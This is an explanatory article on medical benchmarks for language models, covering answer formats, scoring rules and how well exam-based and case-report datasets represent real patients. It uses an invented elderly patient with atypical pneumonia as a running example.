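# Medical benchmark datasets for language models: which specialties they cover, and whether they capture multimorbidity, atypical presentations and incomplete histories

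## What is a medical benchmark, and what would it have to represent?

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of questions or patient cases with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same set to several language models (programs that produce text in response to text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT) and compare the scores. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines the term similarly and stresses that the scoring procedure must be decided in advance.

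Each question or case in a benchmark is called an item. In a diagnostic benchmark, an item usually consists of a vignette, which is a short written description of a patient, and a reference answer, which is the diagnosis that counts as correct. The model reads the vignette and returns a diagnosis, which a scoring rule compares with the reference answer. The model doesn't examine a patient, and in most benchmarks it can't ask questions or order tests either, so it has only the facts that the vignette's writer chose to include.

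Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon (here, the ability to diagnose). They describe its items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A diagnostic score can have low construct validity because the format of the questions requires some skill other than diagnosis, or because the cases are unrepresentative.

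### One patient in four answer formats

Mrs. Ames, an invented patient, is 82 and has diabetes and heart failure. One evening a neighbor finds her confused and drives her to an emergency department. She has no fever and hardly coughs. She takes several tablets a day but can't say which. She turns out to have pneumonia, a lung infection.

A benchmark writer could turn her case into a single-best-answer question, with a paragraph about her followed by "pneumonia", "stroke", "low blood sugar" and "urinary infection", only one of which counts as correct. This format is easy to score, since accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items, but guessing raises the score. If a model knows the answer to a share *p* of the items and guesses blindly among *n* options on the rest, its expected accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*n*. A model that knows 60 percent of the answers will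 score about 70 percent with four options and 64 percent with ten, and Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond MedQA*, note that some benchmark builders have moved to ten options for this reason. A more serious problem is that the options themselves give the model information. A model that would never have thought of pneumonia in a confused woman without a fever can still pick it after ruling out the other three.

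Free-text diagnosis removes that help, so the model has to come up with "pneumonia" from the paragraph about Mrs. Ames. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, put the same questions to models with and without the answer choices, so that any gap between the two scores comes from the format and not from the cases. Free-text answers are harder to score, because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis, but a program that compares strings of letters would mark one of them wrong. Researchers therefore usually have a second language model, the judge, grade the answers. In the simplest arrangement, the judge is given the predicted and the true diagnosis and marks the prediction correct or incorrect. *H-DDx* (2025) uses this method for comparison with its own more elaborate scoring.

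Benchmark designers have to decide how closely an answer must match the reference, so the same broad answer can be wrong in one benchmark and right in another. The grading rules in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) accept synonyms but reject answers that are too broad, so "uveitis" (inflammation inside the eye) is wrong if the reference answer is "sarcoid panuveitis", a specific form of it. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports both a strict score and an approximate one, which accepts a broader code from the International Classification of Diseases.

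The judge also makes mistakes. McKinney and colleagues advise keeping the same judge throughout a study and having people regrade a sample. The judge should preferably come from a different model family than the models under test, because models tend to rate their own family's output higher. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) checked its judge against 1,467 lists of diagnoses that physicians had already graded.

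In the third format, the model writes a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, as doctors do when a case is unclear. Buckley and colleagues have the model return ten diagnoses in order of likelihood, and the judge checks whether the correct one is there and records its position. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis comes first, and top-*k* accuracy is the share in which it appears among the first *k*.

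Suppose a model works through five cases, and the correct diagnosis comes first in two of them, third in one, seventh in one, and is missing from the last. Its top-1 accuracy is 40 percent, its top-5 accuracy 60 percent and its top-10 accuracy 80 percent. Some researchers also report the mean reciprocal rank, one of the measures in *MedReaMM* (2026). It averages 1 divided by the position of the correct diagnosis, counting a miss as zero, which here is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 0)/5, or about 0.50. An accuracy of 80 percent therefore means little without the cutoff. The cutoff also matters in practice, because a list with pneumonia in seventh place helps Mrs. Ames only if a doctor reads that far.

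A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring cases with more than one correct diagnosis. In the viva voce benchmark, naming any one of them counts as a full success. If the reference answer for Mrs. Ames were "pneumonia and worsening heart failure", a model that named only the heart failure would get full marks, even though treating her based on that answer would leave her without antibiotics. A stricter measure is exact-set recovery, the share of cases in which a model names all of a patient's conditions and no others.

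The last format is a conversation. The benchmark keeps the case record hidden, and a simulated patient (usually another language model) uses it to answer the tested model's questions. The tested model has to decide what to ask and when it has enough information. Researchers can then score the final diagnosis by any of the rules above. They can also grade the conversation against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "asks which medicines the patient takes". HealthBench, a large benchmark graded this way, has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria that 262 physicians validated, according to *MedDialogRubrics* (2026). Conversation is the format closest to what a doctor does, but it adds another variable, the simulated patient's behavior. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) keeps the medical facts of a case constant and changes only the simulated patient's manner, so that one version opens with the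 key detail and another stays vague. McKinney and colleagues point out that simulated users typically need their own validation. For example, a simulated Mrs. Ames who lists her prescriptions when asked would not match the patient she is meant to represent.

### Coverage is not representativeness

A benchmark's format determines what a model has to do with a case. Its selection of cases can be judged separately, on coverage and representativeness, which people often confuse. Coverage is which specialties, diseases or types of patient appear in the benchmark at all. Representativeness is how closely the mix of cases matches the mix in some real group of patients. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) compares coverage to Noah's Ark, which has something from every group, and representativeness to a model train set, which has everything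 in proportion.

Imagine a benchmark of ten items, one from each of ten specialties, including dermatology and neurosurgery. At the level of specialties it covers everything. It also resembles no clinic anywhere, since no clinic sees one neurosurgical patient for every patient with a rash. Model A gets every item right except the skin case, and Model B gets every item right except the neurosurgical one, so both score 90 percent. Now put both to work in a general practice where 20 of every 100 patients come about their skin and none needs a neurosurgeon. If each model does as well on a specialty's patients as it did on that specialty's one item, Model A gets 80 patients right and Model B gets all 100. (Anyone who knows the practice's mix can reweight the items to bring this out, but the plain average hides it.)

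A benchmark can just as easily leave out rare but dangerous diseases. A hundred consecutive patients from that practice would represent it rather well, but would very likely include nobody with meningitis, a dangerous infection around the brain that a family doctor may see only a few times in a career. A benchmark that tests whether a model can spot meningitis has to include cases of it deliberately.

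A benchmark also can't match the patient population in every respect at once. Sorting patients by ten specialties, three age bands and three yes-or-no features (several conditions, an atypical presentation, gaps in the history) gives 10 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 subgroups, or strata. A benchmark of 1,000 items would have about four items for each. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard make the general point that no sample, least of all a small one, can match its population on every factor. The builder therefore has to choose which features to match and sample accordingly. Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling (drawing a set number of items from each subgroup) over using whatever items are available.

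### Representative of whom?

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) observes that calling a sample "representative" does not by itself specify what the sample is meant to match. A medical benchmark also needs a target population, the group of patients to whom its score is meant to apply. Defining that group simply as "patients" is too broad, because the same symptom in the same kind of person means different things depending on where that person seeks care.

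When an old woman suddenly becomes confused, the diagnostic problem depends on where she is seen. In general practice, the doctor may have known her for years, most patients have something minor, and illness is often at an early stage, with few signs. In an emergency department, nobody knows her, and doctors need to rule out stroke, low blood sugar and severe infection within the hour. Older patients in urgent care often have complaints that don't point to a particular organ, such as falls or trouble getting about, as *Factors associated with admission to bed-based care* describes for a same-day emergency unit. By the time a confused patient reaches a referral hospital, other doctors have usually looked for the common causes and treated the ones they found. Rare diseases are much more common among the patients who remain, and these patients arrive with many test results.

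A diagnostic method's accuracy can depend on which patients it is tested on. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a pregnancy test evaluated only at an antenatal clinic. The women there are either plainly pregnant or, if they are accompanying a friend, probably not, so the test looks excellent. It does worse in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy. The error that comes from testing a method on one mix of patients and using it on another is called spectrum bias. A benchmark full of clear-cut cases is prone to it, and so is one full of referral-hospital puzzles, though the second may make a model look worse at everyday medicine than it is.

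Once someone has named a benchmark's target population, we can check how well the benchmark matches it. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) propose comparing a benchmark's contents with how often each condition appears in the population's electronic health records, meaning the notes, test results and codes that its hospitals and clinics store.

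### Three things that make Mrs. Ames hard

Specialty and disease are the obvious features to match. Mrs. Ames has three others, and each of them can make a diagnosis harder.

She has multimorbidity: two or more conditions in the same person at the same time. Definitions vary, as Cuschieri, Stranges and Makovski (2024), in *The different definitions of multimorbidity and their implications for research*, explain. The broad version counts two or more chronic conditions and treats none of them as the main one, and some researchers count acute illnesses as well. The wider sense is the useful one for diagnosis, because the pneumonia and the older diseases all produce symptoms at the same moment. (A related word, comorbidity, fits when one disease is the focus of study and the others come along with it. To a heart failure researcher, Mrs. Ames's diabetes is a comorbidity.)

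She also has an atypical presentation, which means a disease appears without the features textbooks list as characteristic. Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, sort a patient's features into four kinds. Primary features are always in textbook descriptions of the disease, like chest pain in a heart attack. Suggestive features are not classic but still bring the disease to mind. Uncommon features are known but infrequent, and chameleon features are classic signs of some other disease. Mrs. Ames has neither the fever nor the marked cough that would be primary for pneumonia, and her confusion comes close to a chameleon feature because it suggests a problem in the brain.

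She is atypical by textbook standards but fairly ordinary for a woman of 82. A systematic review, *Is age associated with different vital signs in adults presenting to hospital*, found that older adults with bacterial infection were less likely to have a fever. *Syndromic case definitions for lower respiratory tract infection (LRTI) are less sensitive* found that hospital patients over 65 with chest infections were more likely to be confused or to have fallen, and less likely to cough.

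An atypical presentation is different from a rare disease, and benchmark builders can easily include one when they mean to include the other. Two of the diseases in Harada and colleagues' review show the difference. Friedreich's ataxia is a rare inherited disease of the nervous system.

| | Typical presentation | Atypical presentation |
|---|---|---|
| **Common disease** | Heart attack with chest pain | Heart attack with only throat discomfort |
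| **Rare disease** | Friedreich's ataxia that begins with unsteady walking | Friedreich's ataxia that begins outside the nervous system, for instance with a curved spine |

A rare disease with textbook features mostly tests whether a model has the knowledge. A common disease in disguise tests whether it will consider a familiar diagnosis when the familiar signs are missing. The second situation comes up far more often. If a hospital admits 1,000 people with pneumonia in a year and one in five lacks the classic signs, that makes 200 patients, against perhaps two with any given rare disease. (The numbers are invented, but the proportion would have to be off by a lot to change the conclusion.)

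Finally, Mrs. Ames gives an incomplete history, one that lacks facts needed for the diagnosis. Facts go missing because nobody asked for them, the patient doesn't remember them, or nobody wrote them down. Better questions help only with the first of these. Mrs. Ames can't name her tablets however well the doctor asks, so the doctor has to think of phoning the neighbor or the pharmacy. How much is missing also depends on the setting. In *Challenges and strategies for general practitioners diagnosing serious infections in older adults*, an interview study with British family doctors, those covering for a colleague or working out of hours were well aware that they knew less than the patient's regular doctor, who can tell whether she is talking the way she usually does.

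These features also make each other worse. Some diabetes tablets can lower blood sugar enough to cause confusion, so without a list of her tablets it is harder to tell whether the infection is causing her confusion. Some heart failure tablets slow the pulse and can hide the racing heart that often goes with infection. Her confusion is both a symptom and the reason her history is incomplete. A benchmark that tested multimorbidity, atypical presentation and incomplete history in separate items would cover each feature but include no patient with all three, as she has.

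### Where the cases come from

Diagnostic benchmarks use three main kinds of material. Exam sets reuse questions written to test medical students and doctors. Case-report sets turn published accounts of single patients, usually chosen because the case is rare or instructive, into test items. Record-based sets use electronic health records, which cover largely unselected patients and have gaps where staff forgot to ask about something or write it down.

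## How are question sets made from medical exams?

Exam sets are the easiest of the three kinds to build because examiners have already written the questions and settled the answers. But they chose the diseases and described the patients to test whether a student is ready to practice medicine.

### The blueprint

The most important exam for these datasets is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which most doctors must pass before they can practice in the US. It has three parts, called Steps. According to USMLE's *Step 1 Exam Content*, committees of medical faculty, researchers and clinicians write the questions. They follow a blueprint, a table that sets the share of questions for each topic.

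USMLE's *Step 2 CK Exam Content* gives the blueprint for the second part of the exam, which covers patient care and has at most 318 questions. The heart and blood vessels make up 6 to 12 percent of the questions, the digestive, respiratory and nervous systems 5 to 10 percent each, and pregnancy and childbirth 3 to 7 percent. The blueprint also sorts the questions by the doctor's task. Diagnosis accounts for 16 to 20 percent, choosing tests for 13 to 17 percent and drug treatment for 8 to 12 percent. History taking and physical examination account for 0 percent, because USMLE tests those in Steps 1 and 3. In Step 1, 60 to 70 percent of the questions ask students to apply basic science.

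These percentages are based on a judgment about what a new doctor ought to know. The National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps develop the USMLE, advises in its manual for question writers that the attention a topic gets should reflect its relative importance (NBME, 2021). An older version, *Test-Item Writing*, tells writers to choose problems that are common or potentially catastrophic.

Exams include catastrophic conditions more often than doctors see them in the clinic. As an invented example, suppose that one in 1,000 people who see a family doctor about back pain has cauda equina syndrome, in which pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine can cause permanent paralysis. An exam committee with room for two questions on back pain might well use one for cauda equina. A model that was always right about ordinary back pain but always missed this syndrome would score 50 percent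 on the two questions and be right about 999 of the 1,000 patients. The committee's weighting is sensible for licensing doctors, since the one missed patient may never walk again, but the score doesn't measure how often the model would be right in that practice.

### The rules for writing a question

NBME now uses only single-best-answer questions. Each vignette is followed by a question, such as "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?", with one correct option and three to seven wrong ones. The wrong options can be plausible, as long as experts agree that they are less likely than the correct one. In one of NBME's examples, a man has rapidly spreading weakness after a cold, and the answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The other four options are all somewhat likely.

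Question writers can check their work with the "cover-the-options" rule: a good student should usually be able to answer from the vignette without seeing the options. A related rule requires the vignette and closing question to contain all the information needed to answer. Both rules help make exams fair, but they also exclude two kinds of patient doctors often see. A history with a crucial gap would break the second rule, and a case that divides experts would have no single best answer.

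Exam vignettes present the facts in nearly the same order. NBME's samples begin with the patient's age and sex, the place of care, the complaint and how long it has lasted. Past illnesses come next, followed by examination findings, any test results and finally the question.

### Mrs. Ames as an exam question

Here is how Mrs. Ames, the 82-year-old whose confusion turned out to be pneumonia, might look after a question writer had finished with her:

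> An 82-year-old woman comes to the emergency department because of a 6-hour history of confusion. She has had a mild cough for 2 days. She has type 2 diabetes mellitus and heart failure. Her medications are glipizide, metoprolol, and furosemide. Her temperature is 37.1°C (98.8°F), pulse is 88/min, respirations are 28/min, and blood pressure is 118/70 mm Hg. Crackles are audible over the right lower lung field only. The neck veins are flat, and there is no leg edema. She is disoriented but has no focal weakness. Her serum glucose concentration is 126 mg/dL. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
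>
> (A) Heart failure exacerbation (B) Hypoglycemia (C) Pneumonia (D) Stroke (E) Urinary tract infection

| In the vignette | In the emergency department |
|---|---|
| Confusion for 6 hours | The neighbor found her confused and doesn't know when it began. Staff who have never met her must also work out whether she is always like this. |
| A mild cough for 2 days | She doesn't mention it. Somebody has to ask, and then decide whether to trust the answer. |
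| Two illnesses and three medicines | She can't name her tablets. The list comes from the pharmacy, if it is still open. |
| Temperature, pulse, breathing, blood pressure | The same numbers, provided somebody takes the time to count her breaths. |
| Crackles over the right lower lung only | A doctor has to get a confused woman to sit up and breathe deeply, hear a faint sound on one side, and judge that it matters. |
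| Flat neck veins, no swelling, no weakness, normal glucose | Four checks out of the dozens a doctor could make. |
| Five options | No list. |

The question writer knew the answer before choosing the facts, which is clearest in the second-to-last row. Flat neck veins and legs without swelling count against heart failure, the absence of weakness counts against a stroke, and the glucose result rules out low blood sugar. A reader who notices this can work backward from the list to the answer. A real Mrs. Ames would also mention many irrelevant facts, such as a sore hip or a bruise from last week.

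The word "crackles" helps in a different way. It is already an interpretation of a sound, so the model doesn't have to identify the sound or account for the possibility that it was misheard. The answer list also helps by guaranteeing that exactly one of five options is correct. The actual woman could have both pneumonia and worsening heart failure, or something nobody has thought of yet.

The vignette does preserve her missing fever, so the exam format can carry an atypical presentation if a writer wants one.

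It also mentions her diabetes and heart failure. Exam vignettes often include other illnesses like this, as background to a single answer. A sample question in the NBME manual describes a man of 58 with diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol, who takes three medicines and has a swollen knee. Crystals in the joint fluid show the cause, and the correct answer is ibuprofen. A doctor treating him would have to consider that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, combined with his blood pressure tablet lisinopril, can harm the kidneys, but candidates get no credit for considering this.

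### What the dataset builders did with the questions

Four sets show the main ways of turning exams into benchmarks. The table gives the part of each that researchers usually report scores on.

| Benchmark | Origin of the questions | Test items | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US part | Study websites for the USMLE | 1,273 | 4 |
| MedMCQA, development set | Indian entrance exams for specialist training | 4,183 | 4 |
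| MMLU, six medical subjects | Free practice material online | 1,089 | 4 |
| MedXpertQA, text part | US licensing and specialty exams | 2,450 | 10 |

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from 61,097 questions in the style of the medical licensing exams of the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. They downloaded Taiwan's official papers from the government's exam website and copied the other questions from websites, including the study sites Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio for the American set. The collection mixes real exam questions with mock ones, and two of the three American links lead to pages for Step 1, the science-heavy part of the US exam. MedQA therefore tests more than diagnosis. One sample question describes a man with signs of the nerve disease ALS and asks which genetic mutation is associated with the disease.

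Jin and colleagues inspected 100 questions each from the American, mainland Chinese and Taiwanese parts. They found that 98 percent of the American questions describe a patient, compared with 25 percent of the mainland Chinese and 31 percent of the Taiwanese. The rest ask for a single fact. They also had two doctors check whether a set of standard textbooks contained enough to answer the questions, and it did for 88 of the 100 American ones. That is reassuring for an exam, but it also suggests that few of the patients described depart from the textbook.

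To stay within copyright law, Jin and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from every American and mainland Chinese question, which left four. This made the questions easier. The chance of a correct blind guess rose from 20 to 25 percent, and a model that can rule out some options can gain more. If a model has narrowed five options down to the right one and one tempting wrong one, and then guesses, it will be right half the time. The random deletion removes the tempting option in a quarter of cases, leaving the model with only the right answer, so its expected accuracy rises to 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2, or 62.5 percent.

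*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30 medical benchmarks run on 61 models, provides evidence that this happens in practice. Models answered another set of USMLE-style questions with four options and again with five, with the order shuffled. The extra wrong option could lower scores a lot, especially for smaller models.

Benchmark builders also have to divide their questions into a training set, which other researchers may use to improve a model, and a test set, which they may not. Jin and colleagues removed duplicates, then randomly assigned 80 percent of the questions to training and 10 percent each to development and testing. Because exams reuse material, a random split can put a question in the training set that closely resembles one in the test set.

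*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) splits its 193,155 questions by exam. They come from two entrance exams that Indian medical graduates sit to get a place in specialist training, and from mock tests for those exams. The mock tests form the training set, real questions from one exam form the test set (6,150 questions), and real questions from the other form the development set. The test and development sets exclude any question whose wording was more than 90 percent similar to another's.

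The dataset also excludes questions without exactly four options or a best answer, questions that needed a picture or a table, and questions containing certain keywords, among them "graph", "map" and "India". Because the questions come from Indian exams, excluding "India" probably removed some material on the country's own public health. The remaining questions cover 21 subjects. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), which reports scores by subject, lists anatomy, biochemistry and physiology alongside surgery and pediatrics. The questions average about 13 words or word fragments, rarely enough to describe a patient, compared with 117 in the American part of MedQA.

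MMLU is a general test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had students collect the 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. They set aside five questions per subject as worked examples to show the model, put 1,540 into a validation set and kept the rest for testing. Medical researchers usually select the six subjects listed in *Improving Medical Reasoning through Retrieval and Self-Reflection with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024): anatomy, clinical knowledge, college biology, college medicine, medical genetics and professional medicine.

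Among the subjects in "MMLU medical", only professional medicine consists of USMLE questions. It has 272 test items, a quarter of the total. The other subjects are more mixed. For example, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) reprints a college medicine question about the main factors that determine success in sport. A high score on "MMLU medical" mostly reflects textbook knowledge, some of which isn't medical.

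### A set that selects for difficulty

By 2024 the best models were answering nearly all the questions in these sets correctly, and some researchers responded by collecting harder ones. For *MedXpertQA*, Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) started with 37,543 questions from two American licensing exams (the USMLE and one other), 17 specialty board exams and several image-based sources. They kept 4,460, about 12 percent, and roughly half of those come with images.

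The first filter used human examinees' answers. For each question, Zuo and colleagues computed a Brier score, the average squared difference between the share of examinees who chose each option and the ideal share, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Suppose 40 percent choose the right one of four options. If the rest split evenly among the wrong options, the score is (0.6² + 3 × 0.2²)/4 = 0.12. If 50 percent choose the same wrong option and 5 percent choose each of the other two, the score is about 0.15. Accuracy is 40 percent in both cases, but the second question scores higher because it is more misleading. Questions with low scores were removed as too easy.

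The second filter used eight AI models. If any of the weaker ones answered a question correctly four times out of four, Zuo and colleagues dropped it. Two models then reworded the remaining questions, in case other models had memorized the originals, and added wrong options until the text questions had ten options each. Licensed physicians reviewed the results, corrected errors and deleted 223 questions.

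On the text part, OpenAI's o1, a strong model at the time, scored 45 percent and GPT-4o scored 30 percent. Medical students and trainees had averaged 43 percent on the original questions, which generally had fewer options. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the models, although Zuo and colleagues expect it to make little difference. The comparison is also imprecise. Because of cost, o1 answered only a tenth of the questions, about 245, so its score has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

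The filters select questions partly because models from late 2024 got them wrong, so the benchmark's difficulty is relative to those models. They also make its mix of cases less representative of any clinic than that of an ordinary exam, which at least follows a blueprint.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Some exam questions lose images or text they depend on when they are added to a dataset. Warner and colleagues had a practicing physician review samples from four benchmarks, including MedQA and MedMCQA. One MedQA question asks about a young woman's nails and refers to a missing photograph. Another describes a 63-year-old man with chest pain, a fast irregular pulse and low blood pressure, and asks for the next step in his care based on an electrocardiogram that is also missing. A third refers to a study summary that the dataset left out.

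Some MedMCQA questions are incomplete. One asks for the right blade angle for cleaning teeth, but its options are just the letters A, B, C and D. Another asks when doctors should prescribe "blockers" without saying which kind. A third asks for the concentration of an eye drop and gives four numbers without units.

Warner and colleagues published examples but no defect rate, so their review doesn't show whether such items make up 0.1% or 5% of the datasets. A correct answer to one of them isn't evidence of medical skill. A model that picks the right treatment for the man with chest pain has either inferred the electrocardiogram findings from his pulse or seen the question before.

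### What saturation does

The best system that Jin and colleagues tested in 2020 scored 36.7 percent on the American part of MedQA, where random guessing scores 25 percent. By late 2024, according to figures that Zuo and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 96 percent on the same part and 99 percent on MMLU's medical genetics questions. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better.

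The averages Warner and colleagues reported in May 2026 are much lower, at 78 percent on MedQA, 66 percent on MedMCQA and 24 percent on the text part of MedXpertQA, but they cover all 61 models tested, many of them small. On MedXpertQA, where guessing would score 10 percent, large openly available models averaged about 29 percent and the smallest models about 15 percent. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer ones have come out since, so the 24 percent average doesn't show how well the best current models perform.

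A model that scores 96 percent on MedQA misses about 51 of the 1,273 questions. The margin of error at that score is about 1.1 percentage points in each direction, so a newer model's score of 97 percent may be due to chance. Defective questions also lower the highest score a model can be expected to reach. If 30 questions needed a missing picture, a perfect doctor would have to guess on those, would get seven or eight right, and would score about 98.2 percent. The model at 96 percent would then be only about two points below a perfect doctor, which is roughly the full width of the margin of error.

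Saturation also hides what kind of errors remain. Fifty-one missed questions could be 51 obscure enzymes or 51 emergencies, and the average doesn't change. The set is still useful for catching damage, though. If a company compresses a model to make it cheaper to run and its MedQA score falls from 96 to 85 percent, something has gone wrong. (Warner and colleagues checked a model that had undergone this kind of compression and found that a mild version did little harm, while a stronger one cost a little on most benchmarks.)

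### Why researchers keep using exams

Question sets made from medical exams are cheap to run. Warner and colleagues estimate that running gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, at its medium setting on all their benchmarks with checkable answers cost about 11 dollars of computing time. Grading is also nearly free because it needs no judge model, but it takes some care. GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the instructions asked for a short answer, so Warner and colleagues had to write a grading program that would accept the letter, the text of the option, or both.

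The questions have also had more quality control than most benchmark builders could provide. NBME describes its manual as the product of decades of writing exam items and training other people to write them. Exam committees learn which questions work from the answers of thousands of examinees at each sitting. *Trusting Your Test Results*, a guide for people who run medical exams, recommends replacing wrong options that nobody picks and looking closely at any wrong option that is as popular as the right answer. Some of the questions that Zuo and colleagues collected had answers from as many as 238,000 people. Few sets of clinical cases come with this much response data, which lets researchers compare a model with human candidates on the same questions.

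A benchmark may not preserve all of this work. A committee may have spent years finding four wrong options that tempt weak students, but MedQA omits one of the four, chosen at random. Mock questions from a study website may never have gone through a committee.

Exam results are most convincing when a model fails. The question about Mrs. Ames gives every fact a doctor would need, in a sensible order, and lists the correct answer among the options. A model that wrongly chooses stroke here is unlikely to do better with the actual patient, who can't say when her symptoms started or what medication she takes.

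## How are datasets made from published case reports?

Doctors write case reports about patients they treated, so a benchmark made from these reports contains real illnesses and test results, whereas exam writers can invent their patients. But several people select or edit the cases before they reach the benchmark, and most of them choose rarer cases or tidy the details.

### From the ward to the test item

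Mrs. Ames's case would probably never be published, because journals rarely print reports of ordinary pneumonia in a woman of 82. Her doctor would have a case worth publishing if her pneumonia had been psittacosis, a rare infection that people catch from birds, and she had been feeding her neighbor's parrot.

This preference for rare cases can make rare diseases heavily overrepresented in published reports. Suppose a region has 100,000 cases of pneumonia, 100 of them psittacosis. If doctors write up one in 20 of the psittacosis cases and one in 20,000 of the others, journals get about five reports of psittacosis and five of all other pneumonia. Psittacosis then makes up about half of the reports but only a thousandth of the cases.

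The doctor also needs a diagnosis to report, so case reports mostly leave out patients who recovered before anyone worked out what was wrong and patients who turned out to have nothing wrong.

Case reports are written after the diagnosis is known, so hindsight shapes them much as it shapes exam vignettes. If a patient caught an infection from a pet parrot, the report will mention the parrot, probably in the first paragraph, even if nobody asked about pets on the evening the patient came in. Two days of treatment for a suspected urinary infection may be reduced to half a sentence.

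Buckley and colleagues tested one part of this effect. Case authors report normal findings that a doctor deliberately looked for, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes, and readers can infer from these which diseases someone was considering. When the researchers deleted such findings from a set of teaching cases, the share of cases in which models put the correct diagnosis first fell by only 2 to 3 percent on average, so the normal findings reveal little about the answer. However, the researchers kept the abnormal findings, which the case authors had also chosen with the answer in mind.

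Editors then pick the reports that will interest or teach their readers. Dataset builders filter again, by date, by license, or by whether the text makes sense without its pictures. They also need one clear answer to score against, so they can't use a case if experts still disagreed about it at the end. Finally, they have to separate the question from the answer, because the report states the diagnosis. With thousands of reports, builders often give that job to a language model.

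| Benchmark | Source of the cases | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| CUPCase | One open-access case-report journal, 2012–2020 | 3,562 |
| MedR-Bench | Case reports published after July 2024 | 1,453 |
| DiagnosisArena | Case reports from ten medical journals | 1,113 |
| CPC-Bench | *New England Journal of Medicine* case conferences since 1923 | 7,102 |
| SDBench | The same conferences, 2017–2025 | 304 |

### Cutting out the answer

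To build the CUPCase dataset, Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025) gave each report to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and instructed it to return the final diagnosis and, separately, the case text without the diagnosis or anything that happened afterward. They refined the instructions on 35 reports, then checked another 35 at random and found that five of the resulting case texts still included the diagnosis. They then ran a second pass, this time telling the model which diagnosis to remove. In a further sample of 35, none of the texts included the diagnosis.

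Finding no leaks in a random sample of 35 cases doesn't rule out leaks in some 280 cases across the dataset. If 8 percent of all the cases still gave away the answer, a sample of that size would miss every one of them about one time in twenty. The check also covered only explicit mentions of the diagnosis. Deleting the word "psittacosis" from Mrs. Ames's report would leave a sentence saying that her doctors switched her to doxycycline, the usual drug for the disease, and phoned the neighbor about the bird.

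CUPCase has a multiple-choice format and a free-text format. To choose the wrong options, Perets and colleagues used software that turns phrases into lists of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared each diagnosis with all 94,766 descriptions in the American version of the International Classification of Diseases. They discarded the closest match, assuming it was the correct answer under another name, and used the next three as the wrong options.

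These options resemble the answer in wording but may not be plausible for the patient. For example, the wrong options for Gorlin syndrome, an inherited condition that causes many skin cancers, include "Goniosynechiae, right eye", which are adhesions inside the eye. An examiner would have offered other causes of skin tumors. The wrong options are also worded like billing codes ("Urticaria, unspecified"), while the right answer uses the report's wording, so a model might pick it out by style alone.

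GPT-4o scored highest of the 13 models, at 87.9 percent, and the weakest scored 77.5 percent. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. Even so, small, old models came within about ten points of the best one on supposedly uncommon cases, probably in part because the answer options helped them. Some of the diagnoses may also be easy, since Perets and colleagues include reports of unexpected responses to treatment, and a patient with an ordinary disease can respond unexpectedly to a drug.

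The free-text results are harder to interpret. Perets and colleagues scored them with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, not whether a diagnosis is right. GPT-4o averaged 76.4 out of 100, and 67.7 when it saw only the first fifth of each case. They describe this as keeping 88.6 percent of its performance and as a good sign for early diagnosis. But their own wrong answer options averaged between 68 and 69.5 on BERTScore, so a model that answered every case with a similar-sounding wrong diagnosis would score about as well as GPT-4o did with a fifth of the text.

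The multiple-choice version of that experiment is more convincing, since GPT-4o still chose correctly 76.8 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Some of this may be real skill at early diagnosis, and some may come from revealing details in the first paragraph of a case report, such as the parrot.

### Newer reports and pickier journals

The CUPCase reports had been online for years when OpenAI trained GPT-4o, so its training data may have included them and their diagnoses, a problem called contamination. To limit contamination, MedR-Bench (2025) includes only reports published after July 2024. Of its 1,453 cases, 656 (45 percent) concern rare diseases, a far larger share than in any general hospital.

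A cutoff date keeps case reports out of models' training data only for a while. A report from August 2024 was new to the models of that autumn, but it may well be in the training data of a model trained in 2026.

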